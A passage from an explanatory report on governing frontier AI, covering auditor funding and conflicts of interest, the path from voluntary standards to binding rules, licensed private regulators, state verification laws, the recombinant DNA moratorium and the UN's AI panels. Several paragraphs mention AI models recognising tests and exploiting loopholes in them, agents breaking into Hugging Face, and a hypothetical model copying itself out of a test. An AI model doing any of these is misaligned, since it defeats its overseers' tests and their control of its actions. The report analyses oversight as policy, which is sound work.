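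Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but a small non-profit auditor could never pay for a major AI accident. Losing its accreditation might worry it more than a huge damages claim. Auditors also need protection from clients who sue over unwelcome findings, and Brundage suggests legal safe harbours for this. These could cover honest work without excusing negligence or lies.

### How today's AI evaluators get their money

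AI companies already choose and hire their own outside testers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). METR avoids part of the conflict of interest by refusing payment for this work, but it still depends on developers for access.

AVERI, which studies and promotes audits but does not plan to become a regular auditor, relies on donations. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. No donor provides a majority of the money, so it could probably survive losing any one of them. Some donors have a stake in the subject, including the AI insurer AIUC and current and former employees of frontier companies, though no executives. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered AVERI free credits to use their models. The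 credits might make it reluctant to criticise these companies, but they matter less than they would if it issued verdicts on them.

Donations can pay for research and trial audits, but probably not for regular, thorough audits of every frontier developer. An audit at the third of the four assurance levels costs several million dollars a year, so AVERI's $7.5 million would pay for only one or two. Donors can also change their priorities.

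Even if donations or a common fund paid for audits, the prospect of a job with the developer would still create a conflict of interest. Kahn notes that developers often make lucrative job offers to the few people qualified to audit them. An auditor who hopes to join a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Higher pay for auditors would help, as would a waiting period before they could work for a company they had assessed.

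A common fund with assigned auditors would also need someone to run it. In Gujarat, the regulator could make a plant accept an auditor it had not chosen. METR and AVERI have no such power, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could refuse to let it in.

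## How voluntary standards become binding, and who writes them

Some private testers have become hard for manufacturers to refuse despite having no legal power. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began by testing wires and lamps for American fire insurers, and by 1998 more than 14 billion new products a year carried its safety mark.

### From an insurers' laboratory to the electrical code

In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of untested wiring ran beside flammable jute and plaster. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and insured the fair partly because of his inspections, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Fire insurers and some manufacturers then paid for a permanent laboratory. Merrill signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, as Brady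 recounts in *129 Years*. A manufacturer had claimed that its asbestos insulating paper neither burned nor absorbed water, but Merrill found that it absorbed water.

*Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* (Wernick, 2018) describes how the laboratory (UL) gained influence. In 1898 it published a list of approved products for insurers and buyers to consult. In 1905 it began inspecting factories to check that manufacturers were still making the product it had tested. By 1916 manufacturers' fees covered UL's costs and insurers stopped funding it, so it came to depend on the companies it judged.

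Products could be sold without a UL mark. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and became very popular, although early models often started fires and UL did not list one until 1926. The mark became much harder to do without where the law required it. According to UL Standards & Engagement, UL's standards are voluntary for manufacturers until a building, electrical or fire code refers to them, which makes them compulsory.

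This system suited electrical goods because electrical fires, like boiler explosions, were common enough for insurers to learn from, and there was time to test products. A UL test usually takes about six months, while OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Customers can make a standard compulsory in practice by refusing to buy from companies that ignore it. Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI lists purchasing rules, insurance and investor pressure as ways to spread AI audits (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). A large customer such as a government can insist on a certificate if at least one good supplier has one. If no frontier developer has one, the customer has to drop the demand or do without the best models.

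Insurers can require customers to meet a standard as a condition of cover. In the early 1920s, aircraft owners needed an airworthiness certificate from UL to insure a plane. The insurance company AIUC does something similar with AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. AIUC loses money if a weak standard lets a faulty agent through, but it may lose customers to other insurers if the standard is too strict.

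Courts can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, so following a well-known standard would help a company defend itself against a negligence claim, and ignoring it would make that defence harder. But a company can follow common practice and still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few tugboats carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

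Under EU law, the authorities presume that a company following a "harmonised" standard meets the legal duties the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then has to show that its method meets those duties. A standard gets this status only after the European Commission has checked it against the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

California's SB 53 can also make a voluntary standard binding. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it takes account of national and international standards. It doesn't have to adopt any of them, but a standard that it promises to follow becomes as binding as the rest of its framework.

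### What the main AI standards check

The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) explains that the standard requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess the effects of its systems, train its staff and keep records. The business chooses the objectives and works out the technical details. It could therefore earn a certificate for managing its risks in an orderly way while taking risks that the public would not accept.

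The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the testing centre CAISI, takes a similar approach. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate. President Biden also ordered NIST to write guidance on testing models for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His administration's later AI plan recommended new NIST standards for particular fields, but did not oblige companies to follow them.

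AIUC-1 involves more direct product testing, but it covers the AI agents that businesses use, not the training of the underlying models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, works on shared safety practices but cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

| Document | What it covers | Could it delay a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
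| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, procedures and records | Only if the company's own policy requires a delay |
| European standards for high-risk AI | Risk management, human oversight and other duties for uses such as hiring | It could delay a product built on the model |
| NIST's framework | How an organisation handles risk | No, because each organisation sets its own tolerance |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents that businesses use | It could delay an agent's certificate and insurance |
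| Frontier Model Forum practices | Methods that leading developers share | No, because each member decides for itself |

None of these sets a common limit that a frontier model must meet before its developer can train or release it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", which the Commission can question.

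China's rules for public generative AI services show that a standard can include a pass mark. As Hadfield and Clark describe them, the rules require a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 500 questions in each set. A service that fails may have to delay its public launch. The rules mainly concern a model's answers to users, including on politics, so they would not reveal whether an agent might escape its developer's control.

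The same pass mark would also be far too lenient for the most dangerous requests. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering any question about making a biological weapon, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Who sits on the committees

Engineers and other industry experts write most ISO standards, and most of these experts work for companies that will use the standards. They know the technology and can tell which requirements are practical. But drafting takes years of meetings, and large companies can pay staff to attend much more easily than charities or small businesses can.

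Some evidence from other fields suggests that participation is unequal. Hadfield and Clark cite research on American accounting standards in which industry groups sent 60–65% of the responses to draft rules. That figure doesn't measure how much those responses influenced the final rules, but a group that never comments is unlikely to change a draft. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The complainant had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of experts on it.

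AIUC consulted several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from America's largest companies when it wrote its standard, according to Deutscher. Many of those executives buy AI, so they have good reason to want agents that work reliably, but less reason to worry about harm to people who are not their customers. The six companies that signed the White House Accord will also meet regularly to agree on "standards and best practices".

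Outsiders may also struggle to get access to the finished documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had published by the summer of 2022, and the licence did not allow them to share copies. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards must be freely available because they have legal effects.

ISO committees work by consensus. This requires general agreement and no sustained opposition from any major interest group on important points, but not unanimity. National standards bodies then vote on the draft. The process gives companies confidence that they can live with the result, but it makes strict numerical limits hard to adopt.

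Suppose a standards committee wants to limit how often an AI agent may attempt a forbidden action. The five companies taking part have agents that attempt one 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 times per million tasks. Two of the companies would fail a limit of 4, and they can keep objecting until the others give way. All five already meet a limit of 8, so it would not require any of them to improve. The committee can avoid the argument by requiring each company to set and document its own limit, as management standards tend to do.

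Hadfield and Clark object to the role of these committees as well as their membership. They think how much danger to accept in return for faster progress is a political choice that private engineers should not make, even if they work openly. Engineers could settle how to build a safe boiler because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what makes an AI system fair and how much risk a useful one may carry, and they can vote out a government whose answer they dislike.

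In 2000 UL announced a partial remedy, under which panels of manufacturers, trade associations, consumer groups and regulators would vote on its proposed standards (*Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*). Such panels give the public's representatives a vote, but manufacturers may still have more time and expertise to put into drafting.

### How late standards delayed the EU's rules

In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The standards were due by August 2025, a year before the legal duties were originally meant to start. Euronews (2025) reported that by April 2025 the two bodies expected to finish in 2026, and that the Commission said it might offer companies temporary guidance instead.

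Adam Leon Smith, who has followed the work closely, blames the number and complexity of the standards, the need for a very large and varied committee to agree, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. Hundreds of experts also argued about working methods and who could take part, because some wanted to meet the deadline and others feared that rushing would produce poor standards.

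In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts already involved to finish the six most delayed drafts. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). That was after the duties were due to start in August, and the Commission would then have had to review the standards before companies could rely on them.

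The AI Act allowed companies to comply without these standards, but they would have had to interpret its broad duties themselves and would have had no presumption of compliance if a regulator disagreed. The EU therefore postponed the main duties to December 2027.

The postponement gives companies that dislike a law a reason to delay its standards. Smith describes honest disagreements, not sabotage, but a company could have had the same effect by insisting on more discussion. Legislators can reduce this incentive by preparing official rules that apply automatically if the standards are late. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in some circumstances.

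### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to make the political choices and leave the technical work to competing private regulators. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Anthropic is one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

The government decides what the industry must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of them and obey its rules, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators can demand data, set requirements and impose fines. They compete to offer cheaper and less disruptive supervision, but all must meet the government's target to keep their licences.

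This differs from an ordinary standard because companies cannot opt out, and from an ordinary audit because the private body also decides how the company must reach the target. Hadfield and Clark illustrate it with the danger that someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
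2. A public expert group licenses testers whose methods give "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. The expert group keeps re-examining the testers' methods and results, makes its requirements more precise as the science improves, and suspends or revokes the licences of testers that fall behind.

Competition between private regulators is meant to draw money and talent into developing technology for testing AI. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could hire enough engineers or take enough risks to develop it themselves. A private regulator could work in many countries. Each government would license only the regulators that met its own goals, so the US and China would not have to agree on a common technical standard.

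But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators may fail where there are only two or three companies to regulate. If three regulators divided the five or so frontier developers among themselves, at least one would probably depend on a single client.

### What the states have enacted

Several American states have adopted parts of this idea under the name "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compared the laws and bills as they stood in October 2026:

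| State | Status | Must developers take part? | Who approves the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; rules for assessors due by January 2028 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | In law; a pilot with up to five assessors | No | The Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In law since July 2026; yearly audits begin in 2028 | Yes, if they are large frontier developers | No agency named, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
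| Virginia, HB 797 | In law; orders a study only | No | Nobody yet |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No | The state's attorney general |

No enacted law contains all of Hadfield and Clark's model. Connecticut sets the standards that AI systems must meet under its scheme, but participation is voluntary. A company that takes part can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Illinois requires audits but has no licensing system. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would combine compulsory checks every six months with federal licences for the assessors.

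California's law became weaker before it reached the governor. In 2025 its supporters wanted to give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. A later version would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has neither provision. It makes an audit against a recognised standard only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm in court, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

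The law sets useful conditions for assessors. They may take a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the state can withdraw their status for conflicts of interest or poor work. A client can still give its next contract to a more lenient assessor, a weakness seen earlier with paid inspectors.

A second California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them but asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology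 told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step, and that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, which California has yet to provide.

### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

If companies can choose their regulator, they may pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark's main answer is that a lenient regulator would lose its licence. They also expect regulators to report competitors that cheat. But they warn that this works only if the government watches the regulators closely, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes followed years of underfunded federal oversight.

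The government could also pay regulators for catching unsafe companies. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tested this idea in a model and found that it fails. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see its choice and then decide whether to be careful. Good testing costs the regulator 1 more than poor testing and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while poor testing catches none. The government pays the regulator 1.2 for each company.

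In the cases that matter most, companies are careful only if their regulator tests well. The regulator's profit then depends on how the government pays it:

| What the government pays for | Good testing, so companies are careful | Poor testing, so companies cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Every company, unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

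A regulator that is paid only for catches earns nothing once its testing has made companies careful, but it still has to pay for the testing. It does better by testing poorly, and then the companies cut corners again. A larger reward does not help, because there is still nobody to catch. Under the other scheme, a regulator that tests well receives 1.2 and spends 1, while one that tests poorly loses the payment.

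Even this scheme did not make every regulator in the model invest in good testing. Some became complacent once companies had learned to behave safely. Much larger payments kept regulators vigilant, but also led them to slow companies down where the risk was low.

The model does not settle the worry about lenient regulators, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them shop around. It also assumes that the government finds out when a regulator has missed something. Suppose instead that the government notices only a share, m, of the cases that a poor regulator misses. For a payment of g per company, good testing is more profitable only if

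g − 1 > g × (1 − m), which means g > 1/m.

The government has to pay more than 2 per company if it notices half of the misses, and more than 10 if it notices a tenth. If leniency also attracts twice as many clients, good testing is more profitable only if g − 1 > 2g × (1 − m), which simplifies to g × (2m − 1) > 1. No payment is then large enough unless the government notices more than half of the misses.

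If the government also took away the regulator's licence, a discovered failure would cost the regulator its future business as well as its payment. But the government can't impose either penalty until it discovers the failure. It can detect failures with self-driving cars by counting crashes, but a regulator that wrongly approved a dangerous frontier model might keep its payment and licence until it was too late to prevent the harm.

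The government could look for failures before they do harm. For example, officials at CAISI might attack a random sample of approved models and penalise the regulator if they easily found a weakness it should have caught. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a second approved assessor review disputed findings. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding its records. These checks require the government to have some of the same scarce experts that private regulators are supposed to supply, as Hadfield and Clark accept, but testing a sample would take fewer of them than testing every model.

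## What scientists and expert panels can do without legal power

Scientists who would never work for a regulator may still sign an open letter or sit on an advisory panel. They cannot fine a company or block a release, so they can slow AI only by changing what companies, governments and the public believe.

### How beliefs affect a race

Experts can give rivals a shared set of facts to argue from. They can agree on warning signs, such as a model escaping from a test environment, before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute them. They can speak publicly to show each company that people at its rivals are worried too, as the employees' statement did in July 2026.

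This knowledge matters most to someone who would hold back if others did. In the earlier example of two cautious states, each held back only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to. If a joint statement by both countries' leading scientists raised each state's estimate from 40% to 60%, both would hold back.

Shared facts help much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where, with the payoffs used earlier, a company gains 2 by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will be careful. They can reduce this gain if they reveal a danger to the company itself. If a panel shows that cutting safety causes an extra expected loss of 10, and the company bears a tenth of it, cheating gains the company 1 instead of 2, so it still cheats. Agreed warning signs make a breach easier to recognise, but someone still has to look for it and punish it.

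### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once stopped some of their own research with a letter. In the early 1970s, they learned to join genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from SV40, a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe.

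Other researchers went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of leading biologists. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they made three recommendations:

1. Scientists should temporarily stop the most dangerous experiments.
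2. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, should set up a committee to draft safety guidelines.
3. An international conference should decide what to do next.

Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

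About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most work on recombinant DNA should resume with precautions matched to the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest banned eating, drinking and smoking in the laboratory, while the highest required air locks, showers on leaving and organisms that could not readily grow outside. A few experiments had to wait, including any that used genes for toxins.

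The NIH issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. They required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can slow their own field, but not that doing so prevented a disaster.

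Several conditions made it easier to keep:

| What helped | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | The methods were new, and few groups had mastered them | About five leading American developers, with Chinese companies not far behind |
| Public funders | The NIH paid for the vast majority of projects and could withdraw its support | Private investors provide most of the money |
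| Little commercial money | The new methods had no practical application yet | Leading developers seek valuations above $1 trillion |
| A short, defined pause | Certain experiments stopped until a conference seven months later | Developers have no common pause, and no agreement on what would end one |

AI most closely resembles 1970s recombinant DNA research in its small number of developers. The most important difference is probably funding, because no public body could stop most frontier AI work by withdrawing a grant. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In the 1970s, American legislators proposed various laws on recombinant DNA but passed none, so the NIH's control of funding partly took the place of a law. During the moratorium, before the NIH had guidelines to enforce,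 scientists' reputations probably mattered more than funding.

Biologists also had less reason to cheat, because they gained credit for an experiment by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. By contrast, an AI company can profit from a training run that it keeps secret. Biology soon attracted commercial money too. Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the new methods, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the NIH had little power over a company that did not need its grants.

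### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They proposed using the pause to develop shared safety protocols that independent experts would oversee.

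The pause proposed in the AI letter was about as clear in length and scope as the biologists' moratorium, but no lab paused and no government stepped in. Berg had stopped his own experiments before he asked others to stop theirs, whereas most people who signed the AI letter weren't training models themselves. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company four months after the letter.

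The letter may still have made it easier to talk about the danger. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though signing it didn't require them to delay anything. In November, governments held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. But public alarm about ChatGPT and GPT-4 was growing anyway, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

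In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second, much more demanding letter. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. In a poll released at the same time, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

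Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics objected that the letter did not explain how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published the following month, includes many of those details, such as limits on training and ways to check compliance. No government has adopted the prohibition, and a year after the letter Amodei called even a pause infeasible.

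The 2025 letter also left open who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. If 90% of them had to agree, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, but if 60% were enough, it could end while many experts still expected a catastrophe. The biologists avoided this problem by naming a conference to decide.

### Two standing panels

A standing panel can keep examining the evidence after public attention has moved on. The governments at Bletchley Park requested the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report lists 32 countries and organisations that nominated people to its advisory panel, including China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft, though the writers decided which comments to accept.

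The 2026 edition found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. It also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. Governments might therefore trust a good test result less. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it does not say how long a company should wait if its tests are unreliable.

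The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its mandate is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI every year, but this excludes military uses, so it cannot assess some of the dangers that make the US and China most reluctant to slow down. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, and no country may have more than two members. The panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

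As far as is known, neither panel has the right to enter a company or demand its records, and both mostly bring together existing research. The UN panel noted in its preliminary report of July 2026 that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Evaluators working inside companies see far more, but a panel can compare their findings with other research and explain them to governments that have no experts of their own.

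The UN panel did this in September 2026, when it published a brief about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, named three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

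Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Six companies signed the White House Accord the following week. The panel may have added to the pressure on them, but the break-ins and Amodei's essay had already brought the subject to the White House's attention. No developer is known to have delayed a model because of either panel's work.

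The UN panel can at least respond quickly. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting and plans a full report in 2027. But its short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and working quickly leaves the panel less time to settle disagreements or catch mistakes.

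### Disagreement, funding and democratic authority

Experts disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that warnings of existential risk give AI companies free advertising and divert attention from the people who decide how the systems behave. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asks why the UN panel put frontier AI and catastrophes ahead of the harms existing systems already cause. It also criticises the panel for presenting a broad consensus when its mandate is to document disagreements as well.

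The panel could answer much of this criticism by publishing the competing views and how confident it is in each. Experts can act without agreeing, as the divided vote at Asilomar shows. But a company that wants to keep racing can always quote the least worried expert, and leaving dissenting views out of the report makes this easier.

Many experts also have ties to the industry. According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Maximilian Nickel of Meta among those with industry jobs. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was founded with wealth from the technology industry. Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts'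 of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

None of this proves that a company influenced the findings, and Tucker and colleagues accept the same about the donors and interests they discuss. Excluding everyone with industry experience would remove some of the people who best understand frontier models. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests to the UN, but by July 2026 the panel had not published individual declarations or the size of each donation. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

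Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the declarations, pooling the donations and setting up a committee that can exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest. The committee could let a Google DeepMind researcher explain how a test works but bar them from taking part in judging Google's model. This would not solve the problem that the panel relies heavily on results from developers or people close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design their own safety tests.

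Even a fully independent panel would lack democratic authority. Governments voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against, but that vote did not authorise the members to decide how much risk the public should accept. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had a similar problem, because they attended by invitation and were largely deciding the rules for their own work.

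The panel's defenders can reply that it only advises and that governments can ignore it. This is a good answer as long as the panel has little influence. If a law made the release of an AI system depend on the panel's findings, the public would have a stronger claim to know how the panel reached them and to challenge them.

### Thresholds set before a crisis

Governments could choose a threshold and a response in advance, then ask experts only whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, a legislature could require a six-month halt in development if a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission during a test. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would only have to establish what the model did.

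A fixed threshold can also help people who disagree about the risk agree on a rule for halting. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $100 million. An executive who sees a 2% chance that a model will cross the threshold expects the rule to cost $2 million, while one who sees a 40% chance expects $40 million. The less worried executive can accept the rule more easily because they think it will probably never apply. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the halt will certainly cost $100 million, and both executives have a much stronger reason to argue that the test was flawed.

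The rule would still need independent measurement, because a company may not reveal how close it is to a threshold, as with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up AI progress. Experts may also choose the wrong warning sign, or a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well. The experts would need a way to revise the threshold as they learned more, as the NIH did with its guidelines, without letting developers relax it whenever it became expensive. A threshold in a company's own policy gives less protection, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026.
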